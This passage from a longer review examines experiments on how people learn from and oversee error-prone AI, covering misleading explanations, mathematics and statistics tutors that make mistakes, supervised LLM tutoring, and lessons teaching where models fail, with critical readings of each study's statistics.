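If the effect is real, false reasons can damage people's descriptions of a subject more than their ability to recognise examples of it. Suppose an overseer recognises most Georgian houses by their general look but now believes that vertical lines are typical of the style. If an AI then labels an Art Deco tower as Georgian and cites its vertical lines, the overseer may find the explanation convincing. The experiment could not test this, because participants never saw the AI make a mistake.

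Participants also trusted the AI about as much with incorrect explanations as with correct ones, averaging 47.1% and 48.8% on a trust questionnaire.

### When a bad reason spoils a right answer

The main-task result suggests that a bad explanation can lead people to reject a right answer. Two earlier experiments provide stronger evidence of this, though neither tested afterwards what people had learned.

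In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs. They used a short test to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts. For each bird, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six of the birds. Some participants saw written explanations, while others saw the three photographs from the AI's training data that most resembled the bird.

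Each incorrect written explanation contained a factual error. For example, the AI correctly identified a Cerulean Warbler, but its explanation mentioned a grey head, which this species doesn't have. Each incorrect set of photographs included at least two birds that weren't the species the AI had named. In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler, but the photographs showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

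When non-experts had first given a wrong answer and the AI was right, incorrect photographs made them 26 percentage points less likely to switch to its answer (p = 0.01). Incorrect text made them only 3 points less likely (p = 0.68), probably because anyone can see when three photographs show different birds, but few non-experts know what colour a Cerulean Warbler's head should be. An error that people don't notice is unlikely to stop them from accepting a right answer, but it may do harm later if they remember it as a fact about the bird.

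Photographs could also mislead experts when the AI was wrong. Morrison and colleagues called a set of photographs "correct" if it matched the AI's answer, so a "correct" explanation of a wrong answer showed three birds of the wrong species. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer 29% of the time when they saw such a set, compared with 57% when the photographs did not match the AI's answer. The mismatch helped them resist the AI's mistakes, but similar mismatches also made people doubt right answers.

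In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues tested a different kind of bad reason. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, but six of those had misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were the names of flowers.

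When the AI's answer was right, students made more mistakes if the explanation was misleading (p < 0.001), even though the puzzles with misleading explanations were somewhat easier. Their confidence did not differ significantly (p = 0.086). Cabitza and colleagues suggest that a bad explanation makes people distrust the answer, but they also conclude from the confidence ratings that students did not realise the explanations were misleading. These claims are hard to reconcile, because students who noticed nothing wrong had little reason to distrust the answer. Perhaps the misleading explanations instead made another option look right. The experiment had too few students and puzzles to settle the question, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

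### How much error people can tolerate

These experiments compared explanations that the researchers classed as correct or incorrect. Baer and colleagues instead varied the amount of error, using heat maps on line charts. People might cope with small errors and struggle only when an explanation's inaccuracy passes some threshold.

Every chart had one important stretch, covering 15% of its length, that contained either a peak or a valley. The simulated AI classified charts with a peak as Class A and charts with a valley as Class B. The rest of the line moved up and down at random, with bumps of about the same size, so people needed the heat map to find the important stretch. The heat map showed where to look but not which class the AI would choose. To make the heat map less accurate, the researchers moved the marked area sideways. At 70% overlap, 30% of the marked area covered an irrelevant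 part of the line.

After practising, participants predicted the AI's answers to 20 new charts. They then described the pattern they thought it used.

| Overlap with the important stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70% overlap (p = 0.006). It did not fall significantly between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a fall of ten points or more. Baer and colleagues conclude that there is probably a threshold between 100% and 70%.

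However, accuracy may have levelled off only because it could hardly fall further. People shown heat maps with 70% overlap were already within five points of the 50% they would get by guessing. Accuracy fell by an estimated 6.6 points as overlap dropped from 100% to 85%, and by a similar 8.1 points from 85% to 70%. A steady decline that stops near the level of guessing would fit these results about as well as a threshold. At 85% overlap, the true loss of accuracy compared with a perfect heat map could be anywhere from nothing to 15 points.

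The averages also don't show how widely people differed. With perfect heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody predicted more than 15 correctly. Less accurate heat maps seem to have prevented people from working out how to use them, rather than making everyone slightly worse at predicting.

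Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heat maps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one, and two described none. Answers the researchers counted as wrong included the line's overall trend and the position of the highlighted area. Some of these people may have learned to associate shapes with classes without being able to say how. Others described the right pattern but predicted poorly. At 85% overlap, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly. They may have known what to look for but not exactly where to look.

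Participants judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heat maps were perfect.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the AI

The building experiment tested whether people could find the correct answer, f(X), while the chart experiment tested whether they could predict the AI's answer, g(X). Someone can be good at one and bad at the other. An overseer has to notice when f(X) and g(X) differ, so both kinds of knowledge can help.

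Neither experiment tested this, because f(X) and g(X) were always the same. Baer and colleagues did not train a model for the charts and instead presented each chart's true class as the AI's answer. A heat map that was faithful to the supposed model was therefore also true of the task. They point out that this may not be so for a real model, which may rely on a spurious pattern. An accurate explanation of that pattern could teach an overseer to expect a particular kind of mistake.

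In the building experiment, the incorrect explanations were at least partly false about architecture. The correct ones were true of the task but not necessarily faithful to the model's reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence on whether a lesson needs to be true than on whether it needs to be faithful.

The two experiments also differed in how much people needed the explanations. A photograph labelled "Georgian" shows the whole building, so people can compare it with others and notice what they share. The important stretch of a chart was hard to pick out among similar bumps, so knowing the chart's class was little help without an accurate heat map. This may be why people learned from right answers with incorrect explanations in one experiment but learned almost nothing from inaccurate heat maps in the other.

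The comparison is loose because the experiments used different subjects, explanations and tests, but it is consistent with the chess results. People can probably still learn from a lesson that gives some wrong reasons if its answers are right and its examples make the pattern visible. Tutoring software, however, sometimes gives wrong answers as well as wrong reasons.

In both experiments, each person saw explanations of the same quality throughout. Real systems are more likely to mix good explanations with bad ones, and Spitzer and colleagues recommend testing such mixtures. If most of the explanations in a lesson are correct, learners might notice one that contradicts the rest, whereas someone who sees only one answer and its explanation can't make that comparison.

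These results suggest that vetting the answers matters most when a lesson about buildings aims only to teach people to recognise the styles. If learners will later judge an AI's reasons, someone needs to vet the explanations too. For a task like the charts, people need accurate explanations even if they only want to predict the AI.

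## Mathematics and statistics tutors that make mistakes

Unlike the AIs in the experiments with buildings and line charts, tutoring programs that use language models can mix wrong answers with correct ones. A student using one has to learn the subject and oversee the tutor at the same time, since there may be nobody else to notice its mistakes.

### How a tutoring program works

An intelligent tutoring system sets a problem and checks the student's work step by step. Suppose the problem is to find x and y when x + y = 5 and x − y = 1. The student writes x = 5 − y, and the program marks it correct. Substituting this into the other equation gives 5 − y − y = 1, but the student thinks the two y terms cancel and writes 5 = 1. The program marks this step wrong and offers a hint, such as that taking away y twice leaves 5 − 2y. It also compares the student's steps with an expert's to keep a model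 of the learner, which is a running estimate of the skills the student has mastered. The program gives the student more problems of the same kind until they stop making this mistake, and then moves on.

In older tutoring systems, people write every hint in advance. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied a tutor like this, in which a cartoon fox called Maddox delivers the hints. Writing such material is slow. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, cite estimates that an hour of teaching material once took 200 to 300 hours to produce and still takes 50 to 100 with specialised software. A language model can write a hint almost instantly, so tutors that use one usually have it write the hints in place of an expert. These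 hints have a high standard to meet, because textbooks and older tutoring systems contain almost no errors, according to *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, an essay from the assessment company No More Marking.

A hint appears beside one problem, but it is an instructional explanation because it is meant to help the student with later ones. A wrong hint may do less harm if the program marks answers against a key written by people, because a student who follows the hint to a wrong answer finds out immediately. A student who asks a chatbot may get the answer and the explanation from the same model, with nothing on the screen to contradict either.

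### Feedback that is wrong half the time or all the time

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them 12 mathematics problems on a tutoring platform. One group received no feedback. The other three received feedback written by a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages. Learners answered the same test questions before and after the lessons.

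Steinbach and colleagues report that learners whose feedback was always correct improved significantly more than those who received none, as did learners whose feedback was always wrong. They report no such advantage for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent longer on the problems than those who received none. Learners judged feedback less accurate the more errors it contained.

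The researchers suggest that people who received only wrong feedback noticed the errors, spent more time on them and so thought more deeply about the mathematics. This might also explain why the half-wrong feedback worked less well. Learners can soon discover that a tutor is always wrong, but if it is right half the time, they have to judge each message separately.

One of the experiment's results counts against the idea that noticing errors produced the learning. Learners who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback, but they did not gain significantly more from it. They may have had less room to improve, and with about 63 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. With groups this small, the poor result for half-wrong feedback may also be chance. If one group does significantly better than the no-feedback group and another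 does not, that is weak evidence that the two differ from each other.

Learners given the always-wrong feedback may also have had more correct information than it seems. In Pardos and Bhandari's experiment, even people who received no hints learned whether their answers were right and could ask the program for the correct answer. Pardos and Bhandari also worked on the later experiment, and if its platform had the same features, learners could have compared a faulty solution with the correct answer and worked out where it went wrong. A solution with one mistake also still shows most of the method, much as the misleading explanations of Georgian houses still mentioned symmetry.

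Steinbach and colleagues contradict themselves about whether learners found wrong feedback useful. In their summary, they write that the always-wrong group rated its feedback more useful than the other two groups did, and later that usefulness ratings fell as errors increased. They probably meant the later statement, because they use it to argue that learners' impressions are a poor guide to what they learn. The ratings are poor evidence until someone resolves the contradiction.

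The experiment suggests that people can learn from a tutor that makes many mistakes. But it gives no reason to add mistakes deliberately, since it did not show that wrong feedback worked better than correct feedback.

### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot for an online introductory statistics course and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot whenever they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search the internet. Each chatbot response had a button below it for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for using it well.

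According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors answered 25% to 30% of practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Li and colleagues describe their setting as quasi-experimental, meaning that random assignment alone did not create the groups they compared. They controlled which errors the chatbot made, but participants decided what to ask it. People who were already struggling may have asked more questions and so seen more errors, in which case some of the gap would reflect their earlier difficulty rather than the effect of the errors. That seems unlikely to explain a difference of 30 points or more.

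The practice scores measure assisted accuracy, because people answered with the chatbot available. Copying a wrong answer from it would have lowered someone's score even if they soon forgot the answer. In other settings, the same measure can overstate how much students learn when they let a chatbot do the work for them. But Li and colleagues also found that errors people failed to notice harmed their learning and their belief in their own ability.

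Interviews and surveys suggested why so few people caught the errors. Some participants checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This can work for an expert, but a beginner may not know enough to have a conflicting belief, or may have a wrong belief that the chatbot confirms. Others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often.

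The harm also varied between people. Stevens News reports that participants with less chatbot experience, and non-native English speakers, were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell furthest among women and people with little knowledge of statistics. Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept, and introducing them once students know the basics and are revising for a test.

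These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a tutor's errors make people think harder. Steinbach and colleagues asked learners how accurate the feedback was, and a learner can sense that a tutor is unreliable without knowing which of its statements are false. Li and colleagues required people to identify particular errors, which is much closer to what an overseer does. Their chatbot's errors may also have been harder to notice, since the researchers designed each one to fit the topic. A learner could probably have caught most of them by checking the textbook, but only if they already suspected an error.

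### Labelled errors and hidden errors

Teachers sometimes use wrong solutions on purpose. A worksheet might show the following working and ask students to find the mistake:

> 2x + 6 = 10
> 2x = 16
> x = 8

A wrong solution to an equation might add 6 to the right-hand side when it should subtract 6. Nagashima and colleagues cite 2013 research by Booth and colleagues as evidence that examining and correcting wrong solutions can give students a deeper understanding than studying only correct ones. They see this research and the results of Steinbach and colleagues as a sign that errors are not harmful in themselves and that much depends on how learners engage with them.

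When a teacher asks a student to correct a solution, the student already knows it is wrong and only has to work out why. If a tutor presents the same solution as a model, the student has to notice the mistake without being told there is one. A student who misses it may conclude, for example, that a number keeps its sign when it moves to the other side of an equation, and will then get many later problems wrong. The benefits of studying labelled errors are therefore little reason to tolerate mistakes that a tutor presents as correct.

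A student whose correct answer is marked wrong by a tutor has a reason to recheck the work and may realise that the tutor is mistaken, but a student whose wrong answer is marked right will probably move on. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper about feedback in statistics courses, cites earlier research showing that students find it harder to detect mistakes when a tutor marks wrong answers right, and that these mistakes harm them. People predicting which students would drop out likewise paid less attention to an AI that agreed with them.

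*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) accepts that a tutor's error could be productive if a student catches it and learns to think critically, but it treats most false feedback as undesirable and aims to minimise it. It also recommends that a system indicate when it cannot determine whether a solution is correct, which would replace some unmarked errors with stated uncertainty.

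The easiest label to add is a general warning. Nagashima and colleagues tested one with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. Before each new method for solving pairs of equations, some pupils read that Maddox, the fox who gave them hints, could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The rest read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. Maddox's hints were always correct.

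The warned pupils asked Maddox for more hints than the others did, about 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 (p = 0.02), but made about as many errors and spent about as long on each step. The researchers suggest that the warning may have made pupils more reflective or less sure of themselves. But asking for more hints is an odd response to learning that the hints may be wrong, and it is not evidence that pupils checked them. Many pupils missed the final test because of cancelled classes, so the researchers do not report what the pupils learned. The hints contained no errors, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps pupils catch errors.

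*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports another quasi-experiment, which tested two changes to a chatbot that did make errors. People using a version with shorter answers were better at detecting errors in logic, perhaps because a broken step is easier to see in a short argument, but they did not consult other resources more often. Shortening an answer gives the reader no new facts, so it is unlikely to expose a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the answer.

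The other version always expressed uncertainty. People adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that hedges every answer equally doesn't show which ones are wrong, so the reader can only trust all of them less, including the correct ones. To be useful, expressions of uncertainty would have to appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make these signals more credible and keep students engaged in learning even when they stop using the chatbot.

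### How often tutors are wrong

If students catch so few errors, the number that reach them matters a great deal. Pardos and Bhandari asked the December 2022 version of ChatGPT to solve about 75 algebra and statistics problems, planning to use the solutions as hints. Checkers found that 32% of the solutions were faulty, each with both a wrong answer and wrong working.

The researchers then tried self-consistency, asking ChatGPT each question ten times and keeping the most common answer. The share of faulty solutions fell to between 0% and 2% in the three algebra courses, and to 13% in statistics.

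Self-consistency works well when a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a problem. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice in ten attempts, which happens more than 99.9% of the time. If the model always makes the same mistake, the right answer has to beat that one wrong answer in the vote, which happens only about 90% of the time. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, voting is more likely to give the wrong answer than a single attempt is. Self-consistency therefore removes occasional errors but leaves systematic ones, which may be why it helped less in statistics. Asking the chatbot again would not reveal the remaining errors either.

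For Pardos and Bhandari's experiment on learning, one of the two checked every hint, and they dropped any problem whose hint failed the check. They then tested 274 online workers, who answered three questions, practised on five problems, and answered the same three questions again.

| Help during practice | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 |
| Hints by human tutors | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 |
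| Vetted ChatGPT hints | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |

Participants gained significantly more with ChatGPT's hints than with no hints (p = 0.011), and their gain did not differ significantly from the gain with human tutors' hints (p = 0.416). The ChatGPT group started about ten points lower, partly because more of its members had been assigned the hardest course, so its larger gain does not show that ChatGPT taught better than people. Still, a model that failed on a third of the problems could produce effective hints once someone had removed the failures. Checking a hint took about 38 seconds, whereas writing hints and entering a problem by hand takes 11 to 25 minutes.

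Studies of later systems have reported lower error rates, though each counts errors differently. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students after a practice exam in statistics at the University of Munich. About 7% contained errors, from small technical slips to misleading explanations of concepts, even though GPT-4 had the correct answers. Their broad definition of an error included anything likely to confuse a first-year student.

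*Beyond Final Answers* (2025) reports that language models gave good support in 90% of algebra tutoring conversations, but only 56.6% of the conversations were entirely correct. Even if each message were correct 97% of the time, a 19-message conversation would be free of errors only about 56% of the time.

### A tutor with a human supervisor

The lowest error rate comes from a trial in which people checked every message before a student saw it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The students used Eedi's mathematics platform, which sets multiple-choice questions and links each wrong option to a common misconception. Students who chose a wrong option received either a pre-written hint or an online chat. In some chats, a human tutor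 wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching, drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one.

Students then tried the question again. Their answer to the first question on the next topic, before any further help, is the closest the trial comes to an unassisted post-test.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second try | Right on the next topic's first question |
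|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The LearnLM Team estimates a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM prepared students better for the next topic than human tutors did. The plausible range for the difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

The review found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted, or 0.1%. One of the five contained a stray phrase in Chinese characters, and another told a student who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". Only one was classed as a mathematical error, a draft that gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2.

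This figure is probably too low. The tutors looked for errors among the 926 drafts they had changed during the trial, so the count leaves out any error a tutor approved without noticing. About a third of the changes were to improve "factual or contextual clarity", and a stricter reviewer might have called some of those drafts wrong. LearnLM also had an easier job than ChatGPT had in 2023. The platform gave it the question, an explanation of the correct answer and the likely misconception. It also instructed LearnLM to ask short questions without revealing the answer, which left it fewer opportunities to make false statements.

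Language models have become much better at school mathematics since these trials, so their raw error rates are probably lower now. Students would then be taught fewer errors, but they would also have less reason to check, and the remaining errors might be harder to notice than those of a tutor that is wrong half the time.

Vetting a conversation also takes more work than vetting a fixed lesson. Once Pardos and Bhandari had checked a hint, any number of students could use it. LearnLM drafted new messages for every student, so a tutor had to read each one before the student could continue. The 17 tutors were qualified teachers, most with more than ten years' experience, and were well qualified to spot mistakes in school mathematics. Some of them also learned from the drafts. One said LearnLM's questions had changed how she asked students about their thinking.

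The tutors approved 74% of the drafts unchanged, and one said she had come to feel disappointed when a session had no drafts. That may be a sensible response to a good assistant, but it could also lead an overseer to read less carefully. Nobody planted errors in the drafts to see how many the tutors would catch, as Li and colleagues did with their chatbot.

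## Teaching people where a model fails

The tutors who supervised LearnLM could catch its mistakes because they knew school mathematics well. Overseers with less knowledge, or too little time to check everything, might do better if they knew which kinds of questions the AI tends to get wrong. Clancey came to think that students should look for cases MYCIN failed on, and Lai and colleagues wanted tutorials to show a model's weaknesses.

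Lessons like these are about the AI, whereas most of the hotel-review tutorials were meant to teach the task. Lessons about the AI have to describe its behaviour accurately, but they need not include the reasons for it. "The AI is bad at questions about flowers" is useful only if this particular AI does get such questions wrong.

### Choosing examples to teach from

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) starts from a simple theory of how people decide whether to rely on an AI. A person facing a new question recalls similar examples from the lesson and does what would have worked for those, giving more weight to the closest matches. If nothing in the lesson is similar enough, the person follows old habits. Each example therefore has a radius, which is how similar a new question must be for the example to apply.

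To choose examples, the method needs a set of questions for which researchers know whether the person or the AI does better. It tries each question with each possible radius and keeps the combination that most reduces a simulated learner's mistakes. It then chooses the next example the same way.

Suppose there are six questions, about roses, tulips, oaks, rivers, volcanoes and acids. The AI is right only about rivers and volcanoes, and the learner is right only about the other four. A learner who always relies on the AI makes four mistakes. Teaching the tulip question with a radius that includes roses and oaks removes three of them. A wider radius that also included rivers would reduce the total by only two, because the learner would stop relying on the AI for rivers, which it gets right. The method therefore picks the tulip question with the narrower radius, and then the acid question, which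 removes the last mistake.

If every question within a radius calls for the same decision, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of examples would. But the guarantee applies only to learners who behave as the theory assumes.

People can't see a radius, so the lesson has to convey it. The learner first answers the tulip question and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the least similar question inside the radius (oaks) and one just outside it (rivers), for which the opposite decision is correct. They also see ten words typical of the questions inside the radius. Finally, they write a rule, such as "the AI is bad at plants but good at geography".

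### What learners wrote down and what they did

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about pairs of Wikipedia passages. The researchers had hoped to teach people about a leading question-answering model, but found only a few small areas where it tended to fail, so they replaced it with a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

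One group of 50 studied nine examples chosen by the new method. Another studied examples chosen by SP-LIME, as in some of the hotel-review tutorials. Both groups then got 15 new questions, with the rules they had written themselves shown on the screen. They could answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it, without seeing the AI's answer first. A third group had no lesson but could see the AI's answers.

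The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's words match the correct ones.

| Group | All questions | Questions left to the AI | Questions people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| – with accurate rules | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| – with other rules | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| SP-LIME | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| No lesson, AI's answers visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

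With the new method, 25 of the 50 participants wrote rules that correctly described where the AI was strong or weak, compared with 14 of 50 in the SP-LIME group. Many of the rest wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow. One concluded that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about a narrower group, such as musicians.

People with accurate rules scored about nine points higher than those without (p < 0.01), but the rules may not be the reason. The AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions, so someone who left questions to it at random would score about 47 on those questions. People with accurate rules scored 53 on the questions they left to the AI, which suggests they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to use it. Most of their advantage came from questions they answered themselves. They may have been more careful readers,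 which would also have helped them write accurate rules.

The choice of examples may have been part of the problem. In simulations, the method lost about two-thirds of its benefit when researchers didn't know which questions people get wrong, and the experiment with real people did not use that information.

### Rules written by a language model

Only half of the learners had written accurate rules, so a later method generated the rules for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how people performed alone and when they chose to rely on the AI. Their program, IntegrAI, then searched for groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they did.

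A language model described each group in words, and the program tested the description against counterexamples. For one group of road images, the model first described highways at night in various kinds of weather, but left out that the roads were empty. The program found an image outside the group, a city street full of cars, that fit the description better than an image inside the group did. After two rounds of corrections, the description specified uncongested highways.

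In each lesson, learners tried a case, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read the description along with advice to use or ignore the AI. The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. People either looked for traffic lights in blurred road images or answered exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, after being shown GPT-3.5's answers and one-sentence explanations. Some participants also saw IntegrAI's advice beside each case.

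| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with advice beside each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, with lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042) but made no difference on exam questions. Advice beside each exam question may have reduced accuracy, but the five-point drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.101).

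Mozannar and colleagues attribute the traffic-light result to what people learned from IntegrAI's groups. But people who practised on examples from another program's groups, without any descriptions, reached 80.4%, and a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the experiment, including those with no lessons, had read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image. The AI was right on 86% of images with no traffic lights, for example, but only 62% of those with one to four. The experiment therefore measured how much the lessons helped people who already had this information.

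IntegrAI was also poor at finding weaknesses that the researchers had planted in simulated AIs. The match between its groups and the planted weaknesses scored 0.02 for road images and 0.17 for exam questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether models fail in patterns

The failure on exam questions could mean that language models' mistakes are too scattered to teach. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated this using questions that people had already labelled by subject or skill. For each group of questions, they calculated

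coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors,

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group.

If a model makes 50 errors on a test, including 10 on a group of 30 fraction problems, that group has a coverage of 20% (10 of the 50 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (10 wrong answers to 20 right ones). Stringham and colleagues considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least a third of its questions wrong.

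| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 11.2% |

Failure patterns therefore exist, but they do not always cover most of a model's errors. Every mathematics subject in MMLU met the threshold for GPT-3.5, so overseers would learn not to trust it with mathematics at all. On the school problems, an overseer who learned GPT-4o's one weak skill would have no warning about nearly 90% of its errors. Finding those errors would require checking individual answers, perhaps with tools that point out likely mistakes. A lower threshold would cover more errors, but would also warn people away from more correct answers.

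Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find these known patterns. Another language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched the patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Descriptions that scored 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important.

IntegrAI averaged between 2.4 and 3.1, depending on the model and the questions. The simpler method of giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5. When the weak subject was abstract algebra, GPT-4o named specific topics such as field extensions, while IntegrAI referred vaguely to complex mathematical problem-solving. These scores measure only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method could score well and still report false ones.

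### Predicting errors instead of answering questions

Stringham and colleagues also questioned whether team accuracy was a good way to judge the lessons. A person may learn that GPT-3.5 is bad at algebra but be unable to do the algebra either. They will then get the question wrong whether or not they trust the AI, and their score won't reflect what they learned. People working alone answered only about half of the MMLU questions correctly, so team accuracy could easily have hidden a benefit. The researchers therefore asked people to predict whether the AI would fail.

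This is a sensible measure for overseers, who can often send a doubtful answer to someone else. But predicting failure from a question alone is different from noticing that a particular answer is wrong.

The researchers recruited 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. For each of 20 MMLU questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large by the usual standards (a standardised difference of 0.88).

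There was no control group, so some people might have improved just by seeing the questions twice. The scoring is a bigger problem. Apparently five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response was to recognise this. People scored 0% on those questions before the lesson, when they had no descriptions to compare them with, and 63% afterwards. That alone would raise the average score by about 16 percentage points. The average gain was 11 points for people with graduate-level training in computer science and 20 for the others. Much of that gain may therefore have come from these five questions rather than from better predictions of GPT-3.5's errors.

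The other results were mixed. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, both of which the descriptions mentioned. But it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, which the descriptions did not mention. People seem to have confused these with sociology, a subject they had learned the AI was good at. A faithful lesson can therefore create overreliance if people apply it too widely. The radius in the 2022 method was meant to prevent this, but a short description gives readers little sense of when its advice stops applying.

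### General warnings and training

A simpler approach would be to teach people that AI makes mistakes without saying where. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested a tutorial of this kind with 249 people, who answered logic questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. They answered six questions before the tutorial and six after it, and the AI was right on four in each set. The tutorial had four more questions, and the AI was wrong on two of them. It showed people the correct answers and explained why any wrong choices were wrong. Other participants answered the same four questions without this feedback.

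The tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy overall. Among people who took it, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% for those who had overestimated their first score (p = 0.075) and fell from 73% to 55% for those who had underestimated it (p < 0.001). He et al. suggest that the tutorial made the second group feel superior to the AI.

Luck may explain much of this. With only six questions, people who guess luckily are likely to underestimate their score and then do worse next time, while unlucky people are likely to overestimate theirs and then do better. The before-and-after comparison included only people who took the tutorial, so it cannot separate the tutorial's effect from luck.

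A warning can also change people's attitudes without protecting them. In an experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a warning-style lesson reduced people's general trust in AI but not the influence of its false statements on their reasoning. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), overselling or underselling a language model changed how people wrote prompts but not how well they did their tasks.

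Longer training does not fully protect people from AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

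Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points (p < 0.0001). These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so the difference on the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

The trial shows that trained physicians can still follow bad advice. Because both groups were trained, it cannot show whether the training helped. That would require giving the same faulty advice to untrained physicians. The trial also does not test lessons about a model's particular weaknesses, because the researchers chose where to put the errors, and even perfect knowledge of where GPT-4o usually fails might not have helped.

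### Lessons that expire

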